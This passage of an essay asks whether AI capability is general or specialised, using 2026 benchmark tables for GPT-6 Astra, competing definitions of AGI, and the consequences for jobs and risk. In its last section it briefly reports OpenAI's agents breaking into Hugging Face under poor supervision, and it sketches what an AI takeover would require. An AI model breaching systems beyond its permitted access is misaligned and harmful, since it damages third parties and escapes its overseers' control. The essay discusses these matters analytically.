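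Limited resources can also be a reason to build one system. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told an interviewer that OpenAI had pulled back from its video generator Sora because it belonged to a separate line of development, and that branching too far is hard to sustain when computing power is limited (R&D World). He and Goldfeder and colleagues may both be right, because developing one model takes fewer resources than developing ten, but running an enormous model on a simple job is wasteful.

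The products on sale in late 2026 reflect both pressures. Meta's Muse Ember is a very cheap model for repetitive work that a bigger model has planned, and OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Some models that appear specialized differ from general-purpose ones mainly in what they are allowed to do. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, which it sells for security and biology, has the same underlying model as the general-purpose Claude Fable 5.2 but fewer safeguards, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

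A collection of specialists also needs something to decide which of them should handle a new problem. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that planning in arbitrary environments is intractable in the worst case, whereas a specialist can exploit the structure of its domain. A general system can do the same once it recognises which domain it is in, but recognising the domain is hard when a problem fits none of the existing specialists. Goldfeder and colleagues say engineers should design the coordination between specialists. Until engineers can anticipate every problem, though, some part of the system has to be general, or a person has to do that part's work.

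### How uneven the best systems are

The general models now on sale are much better at some things than others. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it published the model's scores beside those of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This selection is from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and all the figures are the company's own.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4: research-level mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% |
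| GPQA Diamond: doctoral-level science questions | 94.6% | 96.0% |
| OpenScore String Quartets: reading sheet music (out of 1) | 0.19 | 0.84 |
| OSWorld 2.0: operating a computer | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| LifeSciBench: life sciences | 59.9% | 60.3% |
| AutomationBench: professional work | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| GeneBench Pro: genetics | 32.3% | 37.1% |

The scores in the last column don't show that Astra is a superb mathematician and a poor geneticist. The tests differ in difficulty, and OpenAI gives no human scores for them, so 37% on a very hard test could be better than most geneticists would manage. On OSWorld 2.0, systems earn part marks for unfinished tasks, so 72.6% isn't the share of tasks that Astra completed, although a wire story in The Tribune, *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI*, calls it a "success mark".

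The score for reading sheet music more than quadrupled from the Sol model to the Astra model, and the score for professional work more than doubled, while the score for life sciences hardly changed. A single underlying ability could produce this pattern if the tests were sensitive at different levels of that ability, but it seems more likely that developers worked harder on some skills than on others.

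Newer models have changed some of these figures. TecAdmin reports that in Anthropic's own results from November, Fable 5.2 scored 51.4% on AutomationBench and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9%. Fable 5.2 also scored 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, but that is a later version of the computer-use test, so the score isn't directly comparable with Astra's.

Models are also uneven in their reliability. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, estimates how long a task can be before a model fails half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In late 2025, it estimated 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, but only 27 minutes if the model had to succeed 80% of the time. An employer who can't check the work will care more about the second estimate. METR's tasks are mostly software, and by 2026 it had too few long ones to measure the best models reliably, so its estimates are no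 guide to how long an agent could run a shop.

Some gaps are hard to quantify. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #196* reported that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The same issue describes AI as still "remarkably bad" at writing. If both judgements hold up, AI can help solve a problem that mathematicians had been unable to solve since 1859, but it can't write as well as a decent columnist.

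In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick describes asking Fable 5.2 to turn a small USB keyboard with a few light-up keys into a games console. It had no public instructions to follow, so it read the code of the two apps that control the keyboard and wrote six games that suited the device. When he asked it to start a business, it screened 22 ideas, chose a service that would tell equipment salespeople which park and water projects were coming up for bids, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. He still found areas where it fell well behind people, but says these weaknesses no longer come from simple errors or made-up facts, which makes them harder to describe.

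### Whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI

At the press briefing for Astra, Brockman said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said the term no longer triggered anything in its contract with Microsoft and had become a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), who quotes the exchange in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. Huang posted that "AGI has arrived" and added that 400,000 more of Nvidia's processors would come online next. When he made the same claim earlier in the year, his standard was an AI agent that creates an app worth a billion dollars before it "kind of dies away". TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that 'AGI has arrived'* points out that Huang sells the processors and had recently called the term effectively meaningless.

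Astra had almost completely solved ARC Prize's games. ARC Prize called the result a step change but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". Here is how Astra does on the main definitions of AGI.

| Definition | Does Astra qualify? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's post: able in principle to learn anything computable | Yes, if brains do | An untrained model would qualify too |
| Chen and colleagues: breadth and depth across cognitive fields | Yes | They thought weaker models already qualified |
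| Hendrycks and colleagues: matches a well-educated adult | Probably not | In long coding sessions it can keep notes and search earlier text, but they would count this as a workaround for missing memory |
| Mollick: as good as most experts at most intellectual computer tasks | Probably not | He calls the newer Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI |
| OpenAI's charter: outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Not shown | Its tests cover a small part of paid work, and none of the physical part |
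| ARC Prize: learns any human skill as efficiently as people do | Not shown | The evidence comes from small games with fixed rules |
| Goldfeder and colleagues' SAI: learns to exceed people at any human task | Not shown | Nobody has tested it on most such tasks |

Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reaches a similar view and settles on "proto-AGI". Astra meets only the two definitions that require the least of a finished system, and even Hassabis doesn't think AGI is here.

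Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an essay on a Chinese business site, argues without choosing a definition that the size of the dispute proves no machine has crossed the threshold, because the dispute would be over if one had. This would be a good argument if everyone used the same threshold, but they don't, so people could go on disagreeing however capable the machines became.

Marcus doubts that AGI is the right goal, at least for now. In an October 2025 talk reported by R&D World, he quoted two psychologists who say that "the mind is not one thing" but has parts that work in different ways. He argues that language models copy just one of those ways, predicting the next item in a sequence, and have trouble with problems that differ from their training. He would rather combine several kinds of system.

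His point about unfamiliar problems was stronger before Astra worked out the rules of secret games by playing them. That result also bears on LeCun's complaint that current models aren't intelligent. In May 2026, according to The Decoder, LeCun paraphrased the psychologist Jean Piaget: "Intelligence is not what you know, it's what you do when you don't know." By that standard Astra showed some intelligence, though in a very orderly setting. Marcus's point about the mind's parts still holds, but it is about how to build a machine. A machine made of many different parts could do everything people do, and people are presumably such machines themselves and can do a great deal.

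### Which predictions need a single general capability

Many predictions about AI and work don't depend on whether one machine could do everything. As TechRadar says, an AI doctor has to diagnose illnesses and an AI lawyer has to defend clients, and neither needs to understand five-dimensional topology. If programs become cheaper and better than people at translation or bookkeeping, translators' and bookkeepers' jobs will be at risk even if each program can do only one job. Bauschard likewise argues that schools may have to change what they ask of pupils long before anyone agrees that AGI has arrived.

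In the past, people who lost work to machines could move to jobs that machines couldn't do, including jobs that hadn't existed before. The prediction that people will run out of work altogether therefore requires machines that can learn new jobs as quickly and cheaply as people can. One general learner could do this, and so could a quick method of producing specialists, so the prediction depends on fast learning over a wide range of jobs but doesn't require one machine that does everything. Even then, people would keep the work that others want a person to do, and possibly more if computing power stayed scarce.

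Forecasts that extrapolate from test scores rely on general intelligence being something like a single capability. Someone who infers from models' mastery of research mathematics that they will soon master nursing or management is assuming that these abilities improve together. If developers have to train each skill separately, progress in mathematics is a poor guide to progress in the others.

Some risks require even less generality than the loss of particular jobs does. PYMNTS reports that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser, and a criminal could use such a tool even if it could do nothing else. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, whether or not they counted as AGI. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that such incidents were "totally preventable" and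 that the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do" inside badly designed barriers. If he is right, the incident is evidence that a capable system under poor supervision can do harm without being general in any strong sense, which seems a reason for more concern about present systems.

To take control from people, machines would need broad competence, since they would have to plan, persuade, break into computers and keep the electricity running. A group of specialised systems that worked together well enough would be just as dangerous as one system with a single capability behind all of these. LeCun's main reason for not worrying is his view that the desire to dominate has nothing to do with intelligence. He says the cleverest person in a company isn't automatically the boss. His view could be true of a general machine or a narrow one, so showing that intelligence is specialised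 wouldn't support it.

An intelligence explosion requires a machine that can speed up AI research, and for that it only has to be good at AI research. But for the resulting systems to become better at everything else, either abilities must improve together or the machine must work on each in turn. Whether abilities improve together also matters to people who test models for dangerous abilities. If one capability underlies them all, a few good tests should give warning of the rest. Otherwise, testers have to look for each dangerous ability separately, because a model that scores low on chemistry may still be good at hacking.
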